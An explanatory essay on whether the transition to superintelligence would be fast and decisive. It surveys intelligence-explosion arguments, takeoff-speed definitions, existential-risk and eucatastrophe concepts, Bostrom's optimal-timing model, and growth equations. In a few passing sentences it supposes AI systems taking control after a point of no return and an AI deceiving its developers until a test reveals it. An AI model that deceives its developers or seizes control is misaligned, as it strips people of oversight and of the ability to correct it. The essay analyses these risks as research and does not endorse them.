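# Would a transition from below-human to far-above-human AI within years be one decisive event, and what would that mean for hopeful futures?

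## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The transition to superintelligence is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from below human ability to far above it in most intellectual work. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect this period to last a few years and to determine how the rest of human history goes. If they are right, anyone who hopes for a very good future has reason to care about those years more than almost any others.

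The claim contains four questions:

- Would the transition take only years?
- Would it be one event, or many developments in different fields and places?
- Would its outcome last?
- Would the outcome be good?

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, a three-year transition could leave a world that people keep reshaping for centuries, while a fifty-year transition could end with a single government permanently in charge.

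### Human level and superintelligence

Human-level AI is AI that can do almost all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about human level to superintelligence.

Definitions of both human-level AI and superintelligence vary. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reports expert surveys that asked about machines able to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines human level as the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) counts an AI as superintelligent if it is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets a much higher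 standard, requiring a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

These choices change the answer to the question about speed. Two forecasters with the same picture of the future can disagree about how long takeoff will last, because the one who counts a more modest system as human-level dates its start earlier. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra writes that the people in the current debate who expect human-level AI soonest tend to mean a milder version of it, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

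### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic reason to expect a short takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed it into a few sentences, which run as follows when laid out in steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
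2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

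The condition in step 5 affects whether the outcome would be good, but the paper gives no argument that it would hold. Good nevertheless opened his abstract by stating that human survival depends on the machine's early construction.

Two terms describe the process in step 4. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI ability driven by recursive self-improvement.

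Good inferred what would happen from what the machine could do, and he gave no timescale. Chalmers rebuilt the argument to address both problems. In his version, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after, AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, superintelligence. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research. Chalmers cautiously defines "soon after" as within decades, but adds that "within years" would not be unreasonable. Both arguments depend on the assumption, which Good left unstated, that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems. Chalmers grants this for simplicity and acknowledges that critics may not.

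Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which the machines think faster but not better. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of research as the researchers experience them, and that the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite limit. Chalmers notes that physics rules out unlimited speed, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who published a version of this calculation in 1996, later marked the article obsolete. The calculation still explains why people who take feedback seriously talk about years rather than generations.

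How strong the feedback is depends on how much of the work AI does. Bostrom's way of putting this, as summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide for a reading group on his book, is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort, and from then on each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. The guide uses Google's search engine to show how far an ordinary technology is below the crossover. Suppose Google makes the engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small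 a speed-up to cause explosive growth. The guide's author doubts that Bostrom showed AI would reach the crossover soon after human level, and calls this the most controversial step in Bostrom's argument.

### Fast, moderate and slow takeoffs

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, because that determines how much time people would have to respond. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) lists his three classes as fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Governments can react to each development and engineers can test stronger systems step by step if a takeoff lasts decades, but not if it lasts hours.

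A transition "within years" therefore counts as a moderate takeoff, the kind in which it is least clear how much people could do. Three years is long enough to pass a law but probably too short to find out whether it works. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The experts in the surveys he reports were more cautious. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty.

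Other authors draw the lines elsewhere, often using the words "hard" and "soft". In the definition on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, a hard takeoff can take months, and a soft one takes years or decades. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses "hard" for minutes to days and "soft" for many months or longer. Under both definitions a three-year transition is soft, which makes it sound gentler than it would be.

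"Slow" can also describe how smoothly a takeoff happens, regardless of how long it lasts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Growth then speeds up visibly before it becomes extreme. AISafety.info, an introductory site, likewise notes that a continuous takeoff can still become very fast. According to *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a smooth takeoff may even finish at an earlier date, because people use AI for AI research from early on instead of only near the end. Someone who predicts a "slow" takeoff may therefore agree that the transition will happen within years.

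Writers also disagree about what takeoff speed measures. Sarma insists that it measures change in the AI's intelligence, not the change people see around them. Cotra prefers to measure change in the world, because it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming things it can do. She looks at progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, and counts it in years of progress at the old human pace. On the fast view she describes, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely advances, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs automated factories and chip production as well as software, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with progress speeding up modestly or merely keeping its old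 pace even as AI automates research. The disagreement over whether there will be a takeoff is much wider than the one over how fast it would be.

### Why there is no single date for human level

AI has reached human level at different times in different games, though the terms "below human" and "above human" suggest a line that it crosses once. Bostrom pictures the crossing as a train that might not stop or even slow down at "Humanville Station", an image that fits his own table of games poorly. According to the table, programs beat the world champions at chess and Othello in 1997, surpassed the best Scrabble players by 2002 and matched the best bridge players by 2005, while as late as 2012 the leading Go programs were only as good as very strong amateurs.

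The same holds for more useful work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects results both above and below human level. The model o3 scored 87.7% on a test of graduate-level science in December 2024, above the human expert baseline, whereas people kept a clear lead over robots at ordinary household tasks. Some of these scores are old, including those on GAIA, a 2023 test of AI assistants on which AI has since improved. In newer results, AI has passed human level on particular tasks, but its abilities are still uneven. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and Helen Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that we should expect it to continue.

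An AI that reaches human level in its weakest important skill will therefore already be far above it in many others. *From AGI to ASI* likewise says that the first human-level AI will already be superhuman on many tasks. Part of the takeoff would then have happened before its official start, and the rest could look short for that reason alone. Tobias Baumann, whose view Barnett reports, concludes that thresholds such as "human-level" are the wrong thing to time, and would instead track the share of the world's economic activity that autonomous AI carries out. *From AGI to ASI* keeps the thresholds but defines them coarsely. It borrows from the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. An AI can pass the human score on this kind of average while still failing at things any adult can do.

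*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects human intelligence as the standard of comparison. The paper argues that human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised abilities that evolution happened to favour, so there is no reason to expect the most capable AI to have the same mix of abilities. It proposes measuring how quickly a system acquires important new skills. This is a fair objection to "human level" as a scientific quantity, but it weakens Good's argument less, because that argument can rest on a single ability, AI research. If AI becomes much better than people at AI research, feedback can begin even while robots are still bad at physical tasks such as laundry.

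For this reason, some forecasters now define their milestones by the job AI can do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the term Superhuman AI Researcher for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence as defined above.

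In December 2026 AI is between these descriptions. It proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and speeds up research on its own successors, but it has not replaced the people who direct that research. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this means AI sped up progress by 1.7 times. AI then contributes roughly two-fifths of the progress (0.7 out of 1.7), which is short of Bostrom's crossover but much closer to it than the search engine in the example. All of these forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating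 AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### What "decisive" can mean

People who call the transition decisive may have any of three things in mind.

"Decisive" can mean that the transition greatly raises or lowers the expected value of the future. It can also refer to a point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz treats this as one of several dates that forecasters confuse, along with the date when AI takes over AI research and the date when an AI takeover becomes visible. He expects the loss of control to be gradual but still finds it useful to speak of a point, as he does for recursive self-improvement, which also has no exact starting time. Finally, "decisive" can refer to lock-in, in which some feature of civilisation,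 such as who rules or by what values, stops changing for a very long time.

An event can be decisive in one of these senses but not in another. A treaty that made a war between AI powers much less likely would greatly improve the future's prospects, but a later government could still abandon it. If AI systems took control and then fought each other for centuries, people would have passed a point of no return although nothing about the world had settled. And a form of rule might last for millennia without changing anyone's estimate of the future, if everyone had already been sure it was coming. An argument for one kind of decisiveness therefore needs extra premises before it supports another. Good's argument, for instance, concerns how AI's ability would grow. It would take a further argument to show that the owner of the first ultraintelligent machine gains a decisive strategic advantage,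 meaning enough superiority over all rivals to take control of the world, and another to show that this control would last.

### Which evidence bears on which question

Mathematical models, measurements of AI progress and forecasts bear mainly on speed, which is almost the only part of the claim that can be measured directly. The models show what would follow if feedback had a given strength, and the measurements help to show how strong it is. Historical comparisons also bear on speed, and on whether a transition that looks like one event from a distance was one for the people who lived through it. Strategic arguments about leads, rivals and control bear on whether there would be a single point of no return. The evidence on whether the outcome would last is mostly argument about what could keep rulers or values in place over very long periods. Whether the outcome would be good depends on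 a standard of value as well as on facts. Written scenarios help people judge outcomes by describing them in detail, though the detail doesn't make a scenario more likely.

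## How a transition can be judged decisive, and judged good or bad

In one sense, a transition is decisive if it greatly changes the future's expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Anyone applying this to AI has to decide how large the change must be, whose probabilities to use and what makes an outcome valuable. Philosophers have worked on these choices mostly to define existential risk, and their answers carry over to AI.

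### Existential catastrophe and its opposite

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) reject the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody dies. On the simple definition the eruption is the catastrophe, but most of the damage came with the takeover, after which something was bound to kill everyone sooner or later.

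An earlier definition by Bostrom covers that case. It includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", and the regime destroys that potential on the day it takes power. The definition has trouble with a regime that people have a slight chance of escaping. Leaving it out would exclude something that people have the same reasons to avoid as extinction, but if it counts as a catastrophe and people then escape, the loss was never permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

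On this definition, the regime is a catastrophe when it begins, even though people have a slight chance of escape. If that chance later disappears, they suffer a second catastrophe. If they escape, expected value jumps. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises expected value an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

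Their first example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future. Multicellular life and intelligence may qualify too, if they were not inevitable. Getting past any "great filter", Robin Hanson's name for a very unlikely step on the way to advanced civilisation, also qualifies. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023), a survey of possible definitions, adds the industrial revolution and lists friendly advanced AI among the future candidates. Greaves also suggests that the increase should be at least comparable to the existing expected value, so that the total roughly doubles or more.

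### Before or after the fact

Greaves considers judging events by their actual outcomes, so that an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value of humanity's future. One problem is that nobody could be sure of having seen one. A dictatorship that used AI to take over the world might look permanent but collapse within a decade. Trivial acts could also count as catastrophes under this standard. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and who is born, and a century later one of those people might become a dictator. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help a catastrophe, though not clearly wrong.

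The alternative is to judge by expected value at the time, and the two standards can lead to very different verdicts on AI. Suppose humanity's prospects stand at 80 out of 100, and a company then launches a superintelligence with only a 10% chance of a good outcome, which luckily goes well. Judged by the outcome, nobody lost anything, but the launch cut expected value from 80 to 10, so by the expected-value standard it was an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. The expected-value standard is more useful to anyone deciding whether to permit such a launch.

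Many writers speak of lost potential instead of expected value. Greaves tests what "potential" could mean using the example of a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. If potential is the value of the best future still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because the best future remains possible. If potential is how well things would go if people acted as wisely as they could, the definition excludes many of the worst scenarios, which are bad because people would not act wisely. The definition that works accounts for how likely each future is, which makes lost potential the same as lost expected value.

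The judgement also depends on which probabilities are used. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, which only the inner circle knows. The public's estimate of the future's value collapses when it finds out, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities to get this result. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt suggests thinking of them as the estimates of an outsider who is well but not perfectly informed. A commenter there notes that with personal estimates, people could keep expected value high by not looking into the risks.

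Greaves prefers probabilities based on the available evidence, and asks what an event would cause rather than what it would indicate. For example, if a test reveals that an AI system has been deceiving its developers, everyone's forecast becomes more pessimistic, but the test itself has done no harm and may well have helped.

### Why success counts for less in a safer transition

Judging a transition by its expected value gives a surprising result when people have made the transition safe. For illustration, suppose a good outcome is worth 100 and a bad one is worth 0, which is as bad as immediate extinction.

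| Chance of a good outcome | Expected value beforehand | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 0 |

If the chance of success is 50%, success doubles expected value and so just meets Greaves's standard for a eucatastrophe. If the chance is already 90%, success adds only a ninth. Making the transition safer therefore makes its success less of a eucatastrophe, while increasing the expected value that failure would destroy. As Greaves notes more generally, success that is already nearly certain is close to being the status quo.

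The good future is equally good in every row, so people who want it have no reason to want its arrival to be dramatic. In the 90% row, most of the gain came before the transition. Something raised the odds from 50% to 90%, perhaps a reliable way to check what an AI is trying to do, or a treaty that gave developers time to use it. That lifted expected value by 40 points and left only 10 for the transition itself. If a hundred separate pieces of work each contributed a little, a very good future could arrive without any eucatastrophe.

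Working for existential hope and working against existential risk are therefore often the same activity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord contrast people who avert specific threats with people who try to prepare the world for whatever comes, and describe the second group as seeking hope. Greaves doubts that description, since general preparation may only ward off further dangers. In her simple model, when the odds of success are middling, any action that improves them both reduces the risk and increases the hope.

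The pattern in the table depends on the bad outcome being worth nothing, and some bad outcomes could be worse than that. Suppose the good outcome, worth 100, has a 90% chance, and the bad one is a world of immense suffering, worth −800. The expected value is then 90 − 80 = 10, so reaching the good outcome multiplies it by ten, even though that outcome was already very likely.

Two outcomes are also too few, because a transition could avoid every disaster and still fall far short of a eucatastrophe. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Rounding these figures to 80% and 10% gives an expected value of 8, where the best feasible future is worth 100. Certain survival would raise that only to 10, and the other 90 points depend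 on how good the surviving future is.

### Why an expected arrival is not news

In each row of the table, the average expected value after the event equals the value before it. At 90%, for instance, 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. This holds for any coherent set of probabilities. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up, the rule is:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

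The left side is the probability of H now. The right side is the average of the two probabilities a person might hold after learning whether E is true, each weighted by how likely that result is. The same rule holds for expected value because it is a sum of values weighted by probabilities. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a violation with the witch trials, in which accusers took both fleeing and staying as proof of a woman's guilt. If both results would raise the probability of guilt, it should have been higher already. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) starts from the related intuition that merely thinking about possible findings adds no information and so gives no reason to change one's mind.

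For someone who was already certain that superintelligence would arrive, only the manner of its arrival can therefore be good or bad news. For everyone else, the arrival itself is good or bad news to the extent that futures with superintelligence are better or worse than futures without it. Suppose that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving, and that expected value is 50 if it arrives and 30 if it never does. The current expected value is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46. Arrival would raise it by 4, and learning that superintelligence will never arrive would lower it by 16.

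The rule also applies to the safety work in the earlier example. Nobody could coherently put expected value at 50 while being sure the work would raise it to 90. If the work had an even chance of succeeding, failure must have lowered expected value to 10.

Averaging also limits how likely a eucatastrophe can be. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their confidence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Otherwise the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by likelihood, would exceed their present one. The same limit applies to expected value if no outcome is worse than nothing, so an event that would double expected value can be at most 50% likely.

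Existential hope doesn't require optimism. According to Anders Sandberg's *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, an optimist thinks good things are likely, while a hopeful person may see overwhelming problems and still look for a way through them.

### One step or ten

Even odds can come from a single gamble or from a series of smaller ones. Suppose the transition consists of ten steps, people have a 0.933 chance of passing each, and failure at any step brings the bad outcome. The chance of passing all ten is 0.933¹⁰, or about 0.5, the same as in the one-step case. If the good outcome is worth 100 and the bad outcome 0, the first success raises expected value from 50 to 53.6, and the last raises it from 93.3 to 100. Each success raises expected value by about 7%, whereas success in the one-step case doubles it, so the good future arrives without a eucatastrophe.

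Variance, the average squared distance between the outcome and its expected value, measures how much each step settles. It starts at 2,500 because either outcome is 50 points from the expected 50. For coherent estimates, the variance of the whole process equals the sum of the variances of its steps. Thomas Kwa and his respondents discuss this rule in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove the closely related result that, on average, a coherent person's beliefs move exactly as much as their uncertainty shrinks.

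Seen from the start, the share of the initial variance that each of the ten steps settles ranges from about 7% for the first to about 13% for the last, because a later failure loses more expected value. For people who have already passed nine steps, the last one settles more, an amount equal to a quarter of the initial variance.

Dividing the period more finely makes each part's share smaller still. In Kwa's example, a probability that starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time needs about 2,500 moves on average to reach 0 or 100%. So whether the transition contained "an event" depends partly on how finely someone divides the period.

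Whether a transition is decisive also depends on where the danger lies. If nine steps were harmless and all the danger lay in the tenth, getting through that step would double expected value however finely anyone divided the rest. One of Kwa's respondents describes a forecast that also changes unevenly. It starts with a 50% chance of doom, spread evenly over ten years, and no other evidence arrives. The forecast then moves by about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week, until either the ten years end or doom arrives and the forecast jumps to 100%. Kwa replies that evidence about AI rarely arrives this way, because forecasters learn something from each new system, test and safety result. Both models are coherent, so only facts about AI and its developers can decide between them.

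In the ten-step case, most changes in the forecast would be small improvements. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, explains why a steady trend like this doesn't indicate irrationality. The averaging rule restricts only the mean of future estimates, so a small chance of a large fall can balance a large chance of a small rise. People living through the transition might see their prospects improve nine times in a row and still face the same chance of failure at the tenth step.

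Someone could reply that the whole period counts as the event, however many steps it has. In ordinary usage, the industrial revolution counts as one event even though it took generations. Greaves favours a fairly "thick" notion of an event, which doesn't require an event to be brief but does exclude some things that might happen. For example, founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but never founding one would not. A transition to superintelligence could count as an event in this sense even without a sharp beginning or end.

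The reply is correct, but it may support less than its defenders want. A long enough period settles everything, since the whole of the future accounts for all of the variance. The transition would be special only if it settled a great deal in a few years while much longer periods settled little. Estimates of how much this century will settle, such as MacAskill's, therefore matter more than whether the transition is called one event. Grouping ten steps under one name also doesn't create a single moment at which to act, so anyone trying to improve the odds would still have to find out which steps were dangerous.

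The distinction between events and non-events also affects how to describe a world that never builds superintelligence. If life never arises on a planet, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it is clearer to call this a missed eucatastrophe than a catastrophe lasting billions of years. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that simply never built superintelligence would at most have missed a eucatastrophe. A permanent ban, however, would be an event, and it could be an existential catastrophe if superintelligence would probably have gone well.

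### People now alive or the long run

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever people care about, so the 100 points in the example could measure very different things. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if AI replaces humanity, because the AIs might be intelligent and sentient, or create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today would count the same outcome as a disaster.

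Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows if only people now alive count. He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. His own comparison is with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. Superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when

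(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumed medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to a third.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Under his formula, a long delay is best only when research progresses at a moderate pace. Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting isn't worth the deaths in the meantime. The best delay is about nine years if research removes 10% a year, four years if it removes 50%, and under two years if it removes 90%.

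In a more detailed model, safety improves fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. The best policy is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best launch date differs even among people now alive, because the old and the sick gain most from an early launch and may not survive a delay.

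The harm done by delay depends on whether future generations are counted. A year's delay means that about 2.5% of people now alive die before they can benefit, but for the long run the only loss is the chance that some other disaster ends civilisation during that year. According to Bostrom's summary of Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of this background risk.

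The standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a launch today has a 90% chance of success, another year of research would raise that to 91%, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year. For the long run, waiting is clearly better, because the research raises the chance of success by about 1.1% in relative terms and the other dangers lower it by 0.1%. In Bostrom's basic model for people now alive, launching is better, because a year's wait is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than two percentage points.

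The long-run standard doesn't always favour delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to raise total existential risk if AI is a small danger compared with the others, because superintelligence could protect people from threats such as engineered diseases. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept still more risk. A technical weakness of the standard is that if the future could be unboundedly valuable, its expected value may be infinite or undefined. Sandberg suggests comparing whole probability distributions instead. One prospect is then better than another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some levels it is more likely.

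In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also thinks that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom can answer the first objection by pointing to the limits he set on the analysis's scope. According to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to analyse the long run too, but dropped it to keep the text from growing.

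The objection about preferences is harder to answer, because it applies to the people whose interests Bostrom is measuring. Bostrom includes a model in which people value each extra year less than the last, and finds that this lengthens the best delays only somewhat. But he takes the strength of that effect from health economics, which mostly studies choices about a person's own treatment. People may be far more cautious about a bet that risks the lives of everyone they know.

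### The alternative to the transition

Whether a launch is good also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that launching now has an expected value of 50 and never launching has a value of 30. A ten-year delay would raise the chance of success to 70% but carries a 5% risk that something else destroys civilisation first, so its value is 0.95 × 70 = 66.5. Launching now is then 20 points better than never launching, 16.5 points worse than waiting, and 50 points worse than the best possible future. Definitions based on lost potential imply this last comparison. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that, under such definitions, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe.

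People who disagree about building superintelligence are often comparing it with different alternatives. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone will die anyway if nobody does. His answer is an argument against a permanent ban, but not against a delay that works.

Bostrom argues against long delays partly because he doubts they would work. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including development moving to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes. Computing power might build up during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. In the example, if an attempted ten-year delay had a 25% chance of becoming a permanent ban, its value would fall from 66.5 to about 57, which is still better than launching now. At a 50% chance, its value would fall to about 48, and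 launching now would be slightly better.

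## What mathematical models say about the speed of the transition

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff introduced the calculation in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months. Hutter (2012) calls it Solomonoff's law in *Can Intelligence Explode?* and considers it the most compelling argument that progress could run away.

Infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if speed doesn't double with each one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a refinement by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation needs two years to produce its successor, the second needs a quarter of that time and the third a ninth, and the whole infinite series adds up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the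 times are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so speed never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Solomonoff assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of work. But Ord points out that chip makers have needed ever more researchers and money to keep computing speed rising, and that a new generation of chips takes time to build. Later models allow for progress getting harder.

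### The growth equation

Most of these models start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is a measure of AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k sets the pace at the start, and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. At r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, so growth is exponential and each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if r is above 1, each takes less time and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

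Small differences in r have large effects. Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| r | Time for A to grow from 1 to 1,000 | Time from 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.9 years | 59 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 11 months |

At r = 1.2 the curve reaches infinity after five years. A thousandfold gain can therefore take anywhere from four to fifteen years depending on r, which is hard to measure because the three curves start out close together. After one year, A is 2.5 at r = 0.8, 2.7 at r = 1 and 3.1 at r = 1.2, and measurements of AI ability are too rough to tell these values apart reliably.

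The starting pace matters too. If research begins four times as fast, every time in the table is divided by four, and A grows a thousandfold in 3.7 years even when r = 0.8. A transition within years therefore doesn't require r to be above 1. The thousandfold gain is only an illustration, because the equation doesn't determine how much A must grow between human-level AI and superintelligence.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

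Ord shows how recent modellers derive r from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects that people working at the same time may duplicate discoveries or struggle to coordinate. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, reflects that ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.25, each doubling of A lowers the percentage growth rate that a fixed team can achieve by about 16%.

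With a fixed number of human researchers, growth always slows down in this model. The result can change when AI becomes the workforce. Let C be the computing power that AI researchers run on, and let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research labour each unit of computing power supplies. The total labour is then L = CA, and substituting it into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

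If C stays fixed, the constant δC^λ replaces k, so r = 1 + λ − β. Better AI supplies more labour, which raises the exponent by λ, but the easiest ideas are already gone, which lowers it by β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. With the values above, r would be 1.35.

Because A stands for efficiency here, the model describes growth in the amount of AI labour while the AIs' intelligence stays fixed. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AIs could also put some of their research into becoming smarter.

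### Improvement in rounds

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, as if an AI could use every small gain immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build the next one. Ord shows that this changes which kinds of growth are possible.

Let A_n be AI's ability after n rounds of improvement, and let f(A_n) be the amount that the next round adds:

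A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If every round takes three months, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite at that date, however steeply f rises. For example, f(A) = A² would produce a singularity in the continuous model, but in rounds of equal length it produces doubly exponential growth, which is faster than any exponential.

Three-month rounds also slow growth in the earlier example with r = 1.2. The continuous curve passes 1,000 after 3.7 years and reaches infinity after five. With rounds, A passes 1,000 after 4.75 years and is only about 2,400 after five. The next thousandfold gain takes 21 months with rounds, compared with 11 on the continuous curve. Growth is still very fast, but less of it happens in the final months.

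A singularity is possible only if the rounds become shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that ability reaches infinity in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- Ability grows beyond every limit as the rounds continue.

He calls the first the Zeno condition. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of a year meet it, because they add up to one year. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, although they also shrink towards zero. This second series comes from Moravec's model in which speed rises only in proportion to n.

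The second condition is much easier to meet. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. But even enormous gains per round can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the generation time falls as 1/n, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If it falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, even tiny, shrinking gains can produce one.

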